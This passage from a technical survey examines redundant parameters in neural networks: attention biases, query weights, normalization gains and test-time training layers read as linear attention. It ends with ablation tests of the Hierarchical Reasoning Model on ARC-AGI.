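The value bias shifts a head's output by the same constant wherever the head attends. In the usual multi-head design, a matrix W_O then combines the heads' outputs and the layer adds a final bias b_O. The value bias b_V therefore adds the constant b_V W_O to the result, which b_O could supply instead.

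Whether the value bias matters therefore depends on the question. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, considers which functions the formula can express and calls value biases irrelevant in multi-head attention. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, consider what happens when one changes the bias in a trained model, and call its role very important. The formula can express the same functions without the value bias, but a trained model can still depend on it.

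Namazifar and colleagues tested the query, key and value biases in two sizes each of RoBERTa and BART, language models from 2019. They overwrote one kind of bias throughout a model with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5, then ran the model on 100 sentences from Wikipedia. Changing the key biases altered no entry of the final hidden states by more than 10⁻⁴ in the smaller RoBERTa or 10⁻⁵ in the other three models. These small changes come from rounding and would be zero in exact arithmetic. For the query and value biases, the corresponding bounds were between 1 and 100.

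They also measured the accuracy of classifiers built on the larger RoBERTa, with random numbers in place of each bias:

| Task | Original | Random key bias | Random query bias | Random value bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.410 | 0.318 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.643 | 0.368 |

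Namazifar and colleagues conclude that the value bias matters more than the query bias. The table is weak evidence for this, because much of the damage from large random vectors could be spoofing. When they set the biases to zero instead, the value bias affected the hidden states no more than the query bias did, to the nearest power of ten, and in BART it affected them less.

Training can't use a key bias either. The loss doesn't depend on it, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't change the gradients of other parameters. Apart from rounding, a model trained without key biases from the same starting values and data order would compute the same function. Namazifar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with and without key biases, using three seeds, and measured average losses of 2.9251 and 2.9250. For the smaller RoBERTa, the losses were 5.8890 and 5.8909. The algebra establishes that the two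 versions are equivalent, so the experiment only has to check the code, though three runs per version would be thin evidence on their own.

Freezing the key biases has a small practical benefit when fine-tuning adjusts only a model's biases. In the larger BART model, it removed 11% of the trainable parameters, with no significant difference in summary quality.

### Why rotary position encoding breaks the cancellation

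The key bias cancels only if every key contains the same bias vector when attention takes the dot product. Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on their positions only through the distance between them.

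If the model adds the bias before this step, the encoding rotates each key's copy of the bias by a different angle. Take one pair of coordinates that rotates by θ per position, and let φ be the angle from the query to the bias before rotation. The bias then adds

|qᵢ| · |b_K| · cos(φ + (j − i)θ)

to the score. This depends on j, so the softmax no longer cancels it.

Suppose the query and the bias are both (1, 0) and θ is 60 degrees. The bias adds cos 180° = −1 to the score of a key three positions away from the query, and cos 0° = +1 to the score of a key at the query's own position. If their scores without the bias were 2 and 1, they become 1 and 2, and the two weights swap. In such a model, the key bias raises the scores of keys at certain distances relative to others, by an amount that depends on the query.

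A key bias added after the rotation would still cancel, but one added before a step that normalizes each key generally would not, because the normalization rescales the bias by a different amount in each key. GPT-2, RoBERTa and BART add learned position vectors to the input instead of rotating queries and keys, so the experiments above don't show that key biases are redundant in rotary models.

### Moving a change of basis out of the query weights

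The query and key weights are a matrix version of the earlier example g(x) = a · b · x, in which doubling a and halving b left the function unchanged. Without biases, the score of key j for query i is

xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ.

For any invertible matrix S, we can replace W_Q with W_Q S and W_K with W_K(S⁻¹)ᵀ. The score then contains S S⁻¹, which is the identity matrix, so it doesn't change. (With S = −I, both sets of weights change sign; a later section describes a layer whose learned values can absorb a sign change.)

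Morrow counts how many parameters this makes redundant. If inputs have width E and each head has width D, the head's query and key matrices contain 2DE numbers and S contains D², so the redundant fraction is D/(2E). When H heads share the width equally, D = E/H and the fraction is 1/(2H), which is one half for a single head and about 4% for 12 heads.

For a single head of full width, setting S to the inverse of W_Q turns the query weights into the identity matrix, regardless of the rest of the network. With 12 heads, S mixes only the coordinates inside one head, so it can't remove the query weights.

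*W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need* (Karbevski and Mijoski, 2026) gets around this by changing the basis of the layer's input instead. Attention uses its input X only through the products XW_Q, XW_K and XW_V. If the layer receives XΘ for some invertible matrix Θ, and we multiply all three weight matrices on the left by Θ⁻¹, the products stay the same. Choosing Θ = W_Q makes the new query matrix the identity.

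In one dimension, if the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3, inputs x and y give a score of 2x · 3y = 6xy. Doubling the inputs to 2x and 2y and halving the weights to 1 and 1.5 gives the same score, (1 · 2x) · (1.5 · 2y) = 6xy.

The rest of the network has to supply the transformed input. In a transformer without normalization this takes four changes:

1. Multiply the embedding vectors of tokens and positions by Θ, so that the running total of layer outputs starts in the new basis.
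2. Multiply by Θ⁻¹ every matrix that takes the running total as its input. These are the query, key and value matrices and the first matrix of each feedforward block.
3. Multiply by Θ every matrix that produces an addition to the running total, namely W_O and the second feedforward matrix.
4. Multiply the matrix that produces the final logits by Θ⁻¹.

The new network computes exactly the same outputs, and one chosen layer has the identity as its query matrix. This requires that layer's original W_Q to be invertible, as almost every square matrix is. The model must also allow separate matrices for the input embeddings and the output logits, because the two no longer match after the change.

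This change leaves the queries and keys as they were, so it still works if the model then rotates them by position. An exchange within one head does alter them, so with rotary encoding S would have to commute with the rotations, which rules out most choices of S.

### What normalization and skip connections obstruct

Eliminating the query weights of every layer is harder, because each layer needs its own basis, and the skip connection around each feedforward block carries the transformer's running total to the next layer in the previous layer's basis. Karbevski and Mijoski prove that the elimination is still possible in two cases for models without normalization. In the first, there are skip connections around attention but not around the feedforward blocks, so each feedforward block can convert from one layer's basis to the next. In the second, all layers share the same weights, so they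 can all use the same basis.

They also asked whether a feedforward block could absorb its own skip connection. For blocks that use the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero), they prove that a block of the same width can do this only if some subset of its weights satisfies an exact equation, which randomly chosen weights satisfy with probability zero. Approximate solutions exist. On randomly generated test functions, feedforward blocks with skip connections learned to imitate basis-changed blocks with relative errors of 4% to 6%, compared with 11% to 14% for the best linear map.

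Normalization is an obstacle because it depends on the basis. One common kind, RMSNorm, rescales a vector to a fixed length. Suppose a change of basis doubles the first coordinate. The vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and normalization gives the same result for both. The vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which normalizes to about (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1). To recover the original results, we would have to multiply the first coordinate by 1 for the first vector and by about 0.79 for the second, which no fixed rescaling can do. Karbevski and Mijoski show that an exact fix would require the preceding feedforward block to compute a nonlinear function that standard blocks can't represent exactly.

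Their theorems therefore don't cover ordinary transformers with several heads, normalization and both kinds of skip connection. For those they relied on training. They trained GPT-style models with 12 layers and 12 heads on about 29.5 billion tokens, with the query matrices either learned or fixed at the identity:

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Peak learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
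| Standard | 84.95 million | 0.0006 | 2.944 |
| No query weights | 77.88 million | 0.0016 | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller feedforward blocks | 77.88 million | 0.0006 | 2.955 |
| Standard, narrower throughout | 79.73 million | 0.0006 | 2.956 |
| No query weights, larger feedforward blocks | 84.95 million | 0.0022 | 2.929 |

The model without query weights had 8% fewer parameters than the standard one and matched its performance. It did better when the saved parameters were added to the feedforward blocks. Karbevski and Mijoski conclude that the query parameters contribute nothing to generalization.

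This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The models without query weights had a tuned learning rate, while the standard models kept the usual GPT-2 value. The reduced models' attention scores were also halved; otherwise they would have started out about 1.8 times as large as in a standard model. Each version was trained only once. If seeds mattered as much here as in the 300-million-parameter models of the previous section, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, which is similar to the gaps of 0.011 to 0.015 in the table. Query weights are probably close to replaceable at this size, but showing that models do better without them would require tuned baselines and more seeds.

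Under the theorems' assumptions, the query weights are redundant because W_Q can be replaced with the identity if the surrounding matrices are rewritten to match. Deleting the query weights from a finished model is still unsafe, because it leaves those matrices unchanged. For example, a one-dimensional head with a query weight of −2 and a key weight of −3 gives a score of 6xy. Changing only the query weight to 1 makes the score −3xy, so the head now favours the positions it used to avoid.

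### Folding a normalization gain into the next layer

After rescaling a vector, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain or scale. In most current language models, the output then goes into one or more linear layers. If n is the normalized vector, γ the vector of gains and W the matrix of a linear layer, then

(n ⊙ γ) W = n (diag(γ) W),

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates and diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The new matrix diag(γ)W does the work of both.

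Suppose the gains are 2 and 0.5, and an output of the next layer is 3 times the first scaled coordinate plus 4 times the second. In terms of the normalized vector (n₁, n₂), the output is 3 · 2n₁ + 4 · 0.5n₂ = 6n₁ + 2n₂. A layer with weights 6 and 2 computes this without any gains. Folding a trained model's gains into the next layer this way changes its outputs only by rounding error. But setting the gains to 1 and keeping the weights at 3 and 4 would give 3n₁ + 4n₂, a different function.

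The gains are algebraically redundant, but they can still affect training. The Allen Institute for AI left them out of its language model OLMo. According to Lucas Lingle's *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*, the institute's later OLMoE study found that models with gains did better, as had earlier work on a model called ST-MoE, and OLMo 2 included them.

In an earlier paper, Lingle had also recommended omitting the gains. He then tested the omission on a larger model, with 28 layers of width 3,584, trained on about 105 billion tokens. Learning rates were searched separately for each version. The lowest loss was 2.240 with gains and 2.253 without.

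Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, found a similar difference in a much smaller model, with 120 million parameters. They trained it from scratch without gains. At the same peak learning rate, its final loss was about 0.028 higher than with gains. Retuning the learning rate for the model without gains reduced the difference to about 0.015. In another of their networks, only 80,640 of about a billion parameters are gains.

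Seed noise could account for any one of these small differences. But Lingle, Wang and colleagues, and the OLMoE and ST-MoE studies all found better results with the gains, so the effect is probably real. The retuning is also relevant to the query-weight experiments, because it improved the model without gains by 0.013, about as much as the gaps between Karbevski and Mijoski's reduced models and their untuned baselines.

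### How a redundant factor can change training

Normalization gains don't let the network express any new functions, so they must help by changing how training updates the parameters. Wang and colleagues analyze this effect in a simplified setting with one linear layer and squared error.

Let a* be the ideal weight. Without a gain, the model adjusts its weight a directly to reduce the loss ½(a − a*)². If training takes infinitely small steps along the gradient, then

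da/dt = a* − a.

With a gain, a is the product γw, and training adjusts both factors:

dw/dt = γ(a* − a),  dγ/dt = w(a* − a).

The product rule then gives

da/dt = (γ² + w²)(a* − a).

The gain γ multiplies the speed of learning by γ² + w². Training software usually starts gains at 1, and w starts at 0. The difference γ² − w² stays constant during training, so it is always 1, and the factor equals 1 + 2w². The factor is therefore 1 at the start and 3 when w reaches 1. For whole matrices, Wang and colleagues prove that the model with gains has a strictly lower loss than the model without them at every moment after the start.

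Real training takes finite steps, and most of their experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that already adapts the step size of each parameter. A higher learning rate didn't replace the gains in their experiment. Without gains, the best peak learning rate was 0.002 instead of 0.004, and the model still did worse. The gains apparently do something that a single learning rate for the whole network doesn't.

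Adding more redundant factors provides better evidence for their account. Normally the query, key and value matrices share one set of gains on their inputs. Wang and colleagues gave each matrix its own gains, which could still be merged into the matrix after training, and the loss fell. Adding a second set of gains after each linear layer also helped. These changes don't let the network compute any new functions, so any improvement must come from their effect on training.

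Weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step, is another reason why parameter settings that compute the same function can train differently. A gain of 2 with a weight of 3 gives the same product as a gain of 1 with a weight of 6, but decay shrinks larger numbers by more. In models with about 500 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found that applying decay to gains before a linear layer improved training. Some models also have gains with no linear layer directly after them. These can affect which functions the network can express, and applying decay to them made results worse.

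Researchers have given opposite explanations of what a redundant factor does. For gains, Wang and colleagues argue that learning a product speeds up training. For query weights, Karbevski and Mijoski argue that attention scores tolerate higher learning rates when they depend on one learned matrix instead of a product of two. Both could be right, since a vector of gains is very different from a full matrix.

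## Test-time training layers whose inner learning step can be reversed

The redundant parts in the previous section were individual vectors and matrices. This section is about a whole learning procedure, which a test-time training layer runs whenever the network processes input.

Softmax attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) proposed a layer that instead trains a small neural network on the tokens as it processes them. This network has a fixed size, so later tokens take no more computation than earlier ones. The training continues when people use the finished model, which is why the method is called test-time training, or TTT.

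NVIDIA's introduction to the method distinguishes two variants. In one, the small network learns to reduce the loss on the model's final prediction. In the other, key-value binding, it learns to turn keys into values. This section is about key-value binding.

### How the layer works

As in attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector x by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It then does two things with the small network f:

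1. *Update.* It computes f(k), compares the result with v, and changes f's weights by a gradient step on an inner loss such as ‖f(k) − v‖².
2. *Apply.* It feeds q to the updated network and outputs f(q).

Suppose f(x) = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. A token arrives with key 1 and value 3. The inner loss (w − 3)² has a slope of −6 at w = 0, so a step with a learning rate of 0.25 raises w to 1.5. If the query is also 1, the layer outputs 1.5, halfway to the value. A second step on the same pair would raise w to 2.25.

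Ordinary training sets everything else, including the three matrices and the starting weights of f, to reduce the loss on the final task. A low inner loss matters only if it helps reduce the final task's loss.

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, argue against the usual reading of the update, which is that it stores an association between k and v for the query to retrieve later. That reading appears in the subtitle of Titans, a well-known design ("Learning to memorize at test time"), and in *TNT*, where Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) describe Titans and TTT as networks with "deep test-time memorization modules". It has also guided engineering, because a memory should benefit from a bigger inner network, a better optimizer and more steps.

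### The update as linear attention

Linear attention is attention without the softmax. The output for a query is

Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = q Σᵢ kᵢᵀvᵢ.

The sum on the right is a matrix of fixed size. Each token adds one product to it, so the model doesn't have to keep the old keys and values.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* had already shown that a TTT layer is exactly this if f is a single linear layer that starts at zero. Liu and colleagues extend the result to any inner network that ends in a linear layer without a bias. Write f(x) = φ(x)W, where W is the last layer's matrix and φ(x) is the vector that the earlier layers pass to it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the inner loss L with respect to W is φ(k)ᵀ ∂L/∂f(k). After one step with learning rate η, the last layer is

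W′ = W + φ(k)ᵀg,  where g = −η ∂L/∂f(k).

If φ′ stands for the earlier layers after their own update, the output for the query is

φ′(q)W′ = φ′(q)W + (φ′(q) · φ(k)) g.

The dot product in the second part is an attention score, and g takes the place of the value. Every token in the text adds its own φ(k)ᵀg to W.

The two systems that Liu and colleagues tested use the inner loss L = −f(k) · v, which falls as f(k) grows in the direction of v. The gradient ∂L/∂f(k) is then −v, so g is ηv.

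This algebra doesn't by itself refute the memory reading, because linear attention can act as a memory. If the keys are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and the query equals one of them, the query scores 1 with that key and 0 with the others, so the output is the matching value. The same derivation applies to the last layer of any network trained by gradient descent. A trained image classifier's last layer equals its starting weights plus a sum of such products, and the classifier has still learned from its examples.

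By contrast, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training itself builds an associative memory that maps each layer's inputs to the errors in its outputs. In the notation above, that memory pairs φ(k) with g. The formula supports both descriptions, so only experiments on trained models can show which is more useful.

### Training with the step reversed

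Liu and colleagues ran their tests on LaCT and ViTTT. They used LaCT in a language model with 760 million parameters and in a 114-million-parameter model for view synthesis, which predicts how a scene looks from a new camera position. ViTTT is an image classifier with 90 million parameters. The score for view synthesis is PSNR, a measure in decibels of how closely a predicted image matches the real one. Two of the tests gave these results:

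| Version | Language model, perplexity | View synthesis, PSNR | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent in the inner step | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

The second row is for new models trained with an inner step that goes up the gradient instead of down, so each update raises the inner loss. Performance hardly changed. NVIDIA's project page calls this result "impossible under a memorization interpretation".

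Reversing the step changes g from ηv to −ηv. Because v = xW_V, a model can get the original g back by learning −W_V in place of W_V, which explains the result. In the one-weight example with the dot-product loss, suppose w starts at 0 and η is 1. A token with key 2 and value 3 raises w to 6 by descent and lowers it to −6 by ascent. If the model has learned to give the token the value −3 instead, ascent raises w to 6. The same sign change works for the inner network's earlier layers, because the gradients of all its weights are proportional to v.

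The direction of the step is therefore redundant in the previous section's sense, if the model can produce −v as easily as v. But this also weakens the argument that the layer does not act as a memory. A layer that climbs the gradient with the value −3 pushes f(k) away from −3, which under this loss is the same as pushing it towards 3, so it stores the same association as the original layer. The experiment does refute the narrower claim that f(k) has to move towards the vector labelled as the value in the formula.

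If W_V also starts from random numbers that are as likely to be negative as positive, training with ascent has the same chance of producing any given result as training with descent, so any difference between them is seed noise. The two perplexities, 16.43 and 16.19, differ by 0.015 in loss. That is about the difference expected between two single runs if the noise is similar to that in the 300-million-parameter models described earlier.

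Liu and colleagues don't report what happens when one reverses the step in a finished model, which has no chance to adjust.

The result may also not extend to layers with a squared-error inner loss. For these layers, g is 2η(v − f(k)), which depends on the inner network's current output, so changing the sign of v no longer undoes the reversal. In the first example, each descent step halved the distance between w and 3. Each ascent step would multiply it by 1.5, so ten steps on the same pair would multiply it by about 58. These layers include DeltaNet, a well-known linear-time layer that Liu and colleagues note is equivalent to TTT with one linear layer and this loss.

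### Taking more steps

In another test, Liu and colleagues increased the number of inner steps at inference to as many as 64, without retraining the models. The inner loss fell, as expected, but the models got worse at their tasks. Perplexity rose by a few tenths of a point, and view synthesis quality dropped by several decibels.

The paper argues that if f is a memory, fitting the pairs better should help, or at least do no harm. Its explanation for the harm is that the rest of the network learned to work with the number of steps used in training, so a different number gives it unfamiliar inputs. That is plausible, but it is also consistent with f being a memory.

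The dot-product loss is also a poor measure of how accurately a memory recalls. The loss is −|v|² when f(k) equals v exactly, but it falls to −10|v|² when f(k) is 10v, which is ten times too large. LaCT limits this growth by rescaling its inner weights after each update. Training separate models with 1, 4 and 16 inner steps, and running each with the number it was trained on, would be more informative.

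### Swapping queries and keys

Liu and colleagues argue that for retrieval to work, queries should resemble the keys on which the layer trained f. They checked this in a pretrained view-synthesis model without changing or retraining it. They plotted queries and keys with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, and the two formed separate groups in each of the layers they show. The layer's outputs also differed from its values.

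This is weak evidence, because t-SNE plots don't reliably show how far apart two groups are. In plain linear attention, a mismatch between queries and keys wouldn't matter anyway, because one can change the basis of the queries and undo the change in the keys, as the previous section showed. For example, a query and a key that are both (1, 1) have a dot product of 2. Rescaling the query to (2, ½) and the key to (½, 2) makes them look quite different, but their dot product is still 2. LaCT's inner network is nonlinear, so such a change can affect its output, and the separation is some evidence against precise retrieval.

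The last row of the table shows the result of a more direct test. Liu and colleagues fed the updated network the token's key instead of its query. Performance barely changed, and in the language model it improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.18.

What this result means depends on whether they retrained the models with keys in place of queries, and neither the paper nor the project page says whether they did. The appendix says that all the language models were trained on 100 billion tokens, which suggests retraining but doesn't confirm it. If they made the swap in finished models, those models hardly used their queries. If they retrained, the result shows only that separate queries are replaceable, much as Karbevski and Mijoski found for the query weights of softmax attention. Retraining seems more likely, because queries and keys look so different in the view-synthesis model that a swap without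 retraining should have changed PSNR by more than 0.01.

A retrained model could still retrieve, because if a token's key resembles an earlier token's key, using it as a query returns a good part of the earlier token's value. Liu and colleagues give a different explanation. They say φ changes with each update, so the same key gives one vector when the layer stores it and another when the layer uses it as a query. This explanation can't apply to their simplified models below, which all have a fixed φ, and they don't report the swap for those models.

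### Six steps to plain linear attention

If a TTT layer is linear attention with extra parts, it should be possible to remove the parts one by one. Liu and colleagues did this in six cumulative steps:

1. *Update only the last layer of the inner network.* The function φ then stays the same throughout a text.
2. *Stop rescaling the inner weights after each update.* The last layer becomes a running sum, which a computer can work out for many tokens in parallel.
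3. *Replace the inner network with a single linear layer.* This removes φ, and the scores become q · k.
4. *Use one learning rate for all tokens* instead of a learned rate for each token.
5. *Remove momentum* from the inner updates.
6. *Remove gradient orthogonalization.* This operation adjusts an update so that it is about equally strong in every direction, which stops a few frequent patterns from dominating.

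The steps give the following results. A dash means that the system never had the part in question.

| Version | Language model, perplexity | View synthesis, PSNR | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| After step 1 | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| After step 2 | 16.31 | 25.93 | – |
| After step 3 | 16.23 | 25.71 | 79.39% |
| After step 4 | 16.12 | 25.70 | – |
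| After step 5 | 15.97 | – | – |
| After step 6 (linear attention) | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

(ViTTT doesn't orthogonalize its gradients, so for image classification the last step removes gradient normalization instead.)

Liu and colleagues call the total loss of performance minor, at about 0.4 in perplexity, the difference between linear attention (16.80) and the original LaCT (16.43). But linear attention is 0.87 worse than the best version, the one after step 1, which scores 15.93. The smaller gap is the published LaCT's gain over linear attention. The larger gap is the gain possible with a better choice of parts, though it is probably a slight overestimate, because the best of seven single runs is likely to have benefited from chance.

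Almost all of the larger gap comes from the last step, which removed orthogonalization. After step 5 the inner network was a single linear layer with no momentum, and perplexity was still 15.97. Removing orthogonalization raised it to 16.80. That is an increase of 0.051 in loss, more than four times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two runs. The perplexity changes of 0.08 to 0.15 in the three steps before the last are well within that noise.

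Orthogonalization therefore seems to help the language model, but the order of the steps may exaggerate how much. Rescaling the weights and orthogonalizing the updates both keep the inner weights from growing too large. Step 2 had already removed the rescaling, so step 6 may have removed the only remaining limit on their growth. Removing orthogonalization from the original LaCT would show whether rescaling can compensate for its absence, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do when other heads are removed.

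In view synthesis, only step 3 made a noticeable difference. It lowered the score by 0.22 decibels, equivalent to about 5% more squared error. Liu and colleagues conclude that a deeper inner network is useful for that task. They don't report the variation between runs, so it is hard to say how firm this conclusion is.

Speed is the clearest gain. The original LaCT layer processed 4.3 million tokens per second at inference. Updating only the last layer raised this to 10.6 million, and linear attention in parallel form reached 124.6 million. The model as a whole sped up less because its other parts also take time. With the first two steps and the parallel form, it trained 1.19 times as fast.

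### Parts that the algebra does not quite absorb

Liu and colleagues describe several of the removed parts as redundant, but most are not exactly redundant in the sense of the previous section. For example, they say the values can absorb each token's learning rate because g is the rate times v. But if the rate depends on the token, the product is generally not a linear function of x, so no choice of W_V reproduces it exactly. Experiments give better evidence that a per-token rate is unnecessary. LaCT did no worse with a single rate, and ViTTT's designers had already found that a constant rate of 1 was enough.

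Momentum has a similar effect. If each update carries over half of the previous one, the newest token has a weight of 1 in the running sum, the one before it 1.5 and the one before that 1.75, approaching 2 for old tokens. These weights change as new tokens arrive, so fixed matrices can't reproduce them. Liu and colleagues' theorem accounts for them by including them in g. The layer keeps the form of linear attention but computes a different function from plain linear attention.

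Orthogonalization doesn't fit the derivation. LaCT orthogonalizes an update that has accumulated over many tokens, whereas the formula that Liu and colleagues give for LaCT orthogonalizes each token's contribution separately and then adds up the results. For one-dimensional updates, orthogonalizing keeps only the sign. Given contributions of 3 and −1, LaCT would add them to get 2 and then orthogonalize that to 1, while the formula would turn them into 1 and −1, which add up to 0. The layer still multiplies the query by a matrix, but that matrix is no longer a sum with one product per token. Removing orthogonalization, the part that fits the linear-attention account least well, also did the most damage to the language model.

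### How much of the memory reading survives

The inner step is better described as repurposed than as decorative. In these models, it adds each token's contribution to a matrix that later tokens read. The formula presents the step as learning to predict values from keys, but the models work about as well when the step is reversed, and a better fit doesn't improve them. The step still matters because it is the only way for one token to affect another within the layer, and taking extra steps in a finished model changes the results.

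All of this is compatible with a weaker version of the memory interpretation, in which the layer keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens and retrieves whatever matches each new one. Average perplexity, image quality and classification accuracy are poor tests of this, because a model can do well on all three without recalling any particular detail. A better test would place a fact early in a long text, ask for it later, and check whether reversing the inner learning step or swapping the queries changes the answer.

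The evidence also covers few designs. The theorem requires a linear last layer with no bias. ViTTT's inner network multiplies two parts together instead of ending in such a layer, so Liu and colleagues had to derive a similar form for it separately. They didn't run experiments on Titans, and they exclude the TTT variant that trains on the final prediction.

Proponents of the memory reading mainly cite the models it helps them build. Behrouz and colleagues used it to design Hope, which combines a layer that learns its own update rule with memories that change at different speeds. They report promising results in language modelling, continual learning and reasoning over long texts. These results are a good reason to use the idea when designing models, but they don't show how a trained layer works, because a design can succeed for reasons other than the one that inspired it.

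A later study does find a benefit from the nonlinear inner network that Liu and colleagues could mostly remove. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, took an image classifier with softmax attention and 72.05% accuracy, kept its weights, and replaced the attention with cheaper layers. They then trained either the new parameters alone or the whole network:

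| Replacement | New parameters only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3.71% | 63.30% |
| Linear attention with extra query and key projections | 24.39% | 66.23% |
| TTT, one gated layer | 61.95% | 67.59% |
| TTT, two layers | 65.98% | 68.14% |
| TTT with the kind of inner network LaCT uses | 67.33% | 69.25% |

The 3.71% is not a fair comparison because plain linear attention adds no parameters, so nothing was trained. The second row has as many new parameters as the two-layer TTT network but is still 42 points behind it with the old weights frozen and 2 points behind after full training. In ViTTT, replacing the inner network with a linear layer lowered the score by only 0.24 points, probably because ViTTT's other weights could adapt to the simpler layer from the start of training, whereas the weights here had already adapted to softmax attention. The result shows that whether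 the inner network can be replaced depends on where training starts. It doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' theorem, which allows φ to be nonlinear, and it doesn't test recall.

The same conversion also made the average key a problem. Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the output of softmax attention, as the previous section showed for key biases, so the training loss doesn't penalize a large shared vector. In a pretrained classifier, the average key was about half as long as a typical key, compared with 7% at random initialization. A TTT layer doesn't cancel this shared part, so it affects every inner update. When Li and colleagues left it in, training became unstable. Subtracting the average key was enough to fix this, and accuracy reached 71.15%.

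## The two-level design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small network whose formula divides the work between a slow module for planning and a fast one for details. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) credit this division for the model's results. Later tests suggest that a network without the division does about as well, although changing it inside an HRM makes performance worse.

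The Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published HRM, a model with 27 million parameters, in June 2025. It solves grid puzzles, including hard Sudokus, shortest paths through mazes, and tasks from the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each ARC-AGI task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. HRM was trained on only about 1,000 examples per benchmark and solved 40.3% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model of the time, scored 34.5%.

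### How the model works

The network carries two states, z_L and z_H, and has a four-layer transformer to update each of them. The fast L module runs several times in a row:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x),

where x is the puzzle in vector form. The slow H module then runs once:

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

These steps make up one cycle. The standard settings are two L steps per cycle and two cycles per full pass, called a segment, so each segment runs the L module four times and the H module twice. An output layer then converts z_H into an answer for every cell of the grid.

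Three other parts surround the modules:

- *The outer loop* passes both states on to another segment, up to 16 times. Training computes the loss and updates the parameters after every segment. The gradient goes back only through the last L step and the last H step, which saves memory.
- *The halting signal* is an estimate, computed from z_H, of whether to stop or run another segment. During training it decides when to move on to a new puzzle. As Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, point out, the released code ignores it at evaluation and almost always runs the maximum number of segments.
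- *The puzzle identifier* is a learned vector that tells the network which ARC-AGI task it is facing. Training uses many altered copies of each task, with the grids rotated, reflected or recoloured, and each copy has its own identifier. The network sees one input grid and the identifier, but never the other example pairs.

### The case for the hierarchy

Wang and colleagues describe the H module as "responsible for slow, abstract planning" and the L module as handling "rapid, detailed computations". They argue that an ordinary recurrent network settles into a fixed state too early, after which further steps do nothing. In HRM, the L module settles into a fixed state that depends on the current value of z_H. When the H module changes z_H, the L module starts moving towards a new fixed state. They call this *hierarchical convergence*, and say that it lets the H module direct the overall strategy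 while the L module carries out the search.

The paper's main evidence is a comparison with an eight-layer transformer of the same size. The transformer scored 21.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and failed completely on the Sudokus and mazes, where HRM scored 55.0% and 74.5%. But HRM adds both the hierarchy and adaptive halting, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

They also measured how many directions each state varies in, using the participation ratio

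PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the state's principal directions. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, PR is 10, and if it all lies in one direction, PR is 1. In a trained HRM solving 100 Sudokus, PR was 90 for z_H and 30 for z_L. In an untrained network the two were nearly equal, at 41 and 42. Wang and colleagues compare this to the mouse cortex, where activity in higher areas also varies in more directions.

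The result shows that training made the two states different, but not that one of them plans. The ratio for z_H also rose as Wang and colleagues included more puzzles, which we would expect if z_H simply stored each puzzle's answer. They call the evidence correlational and leave open whether the model needs the hierarchy.

### ARC Prize's tests

In August 2025, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published its tests of HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first ran the model on semi-private tasks, which are not available online. HRM solved 32% of 100 such tasks from ARC-AGI-1, compared with a claimed 41% on the public ones. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it solved 2% of 120 semi-private tasks. ARC Prize considered the drop on ARC-AGI-1 larger than usual but too small to suggest that HRM had overfitted to the public tasks.

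It then changed one part of the system at a time and measured accuracy on the public evaluation tasks:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Transformer of equal size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM, and level with it at one outer loop |
| More or fewer H or L steps than 2 and 2 | Worse |
| Two outer loops instead of one | 13 points better |
| Eight outer loops instead of one | Accuracy doubles |
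| Training with up to 16 loops, then running only one | Over 15 points better than training with one |
| Always 16 loops in training, with no learned halting | Worse by a few points at most |
| Training only on the evaluation tasks | 31% instead of 41% |

The transformer came this close to HRM without any tuning of its training settings. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) gives the scores as 35.7% for the transformer and 39.0% for HRM. With 400 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, even before counting variation between random seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is clearly much smaller than the effect of the outer loop.

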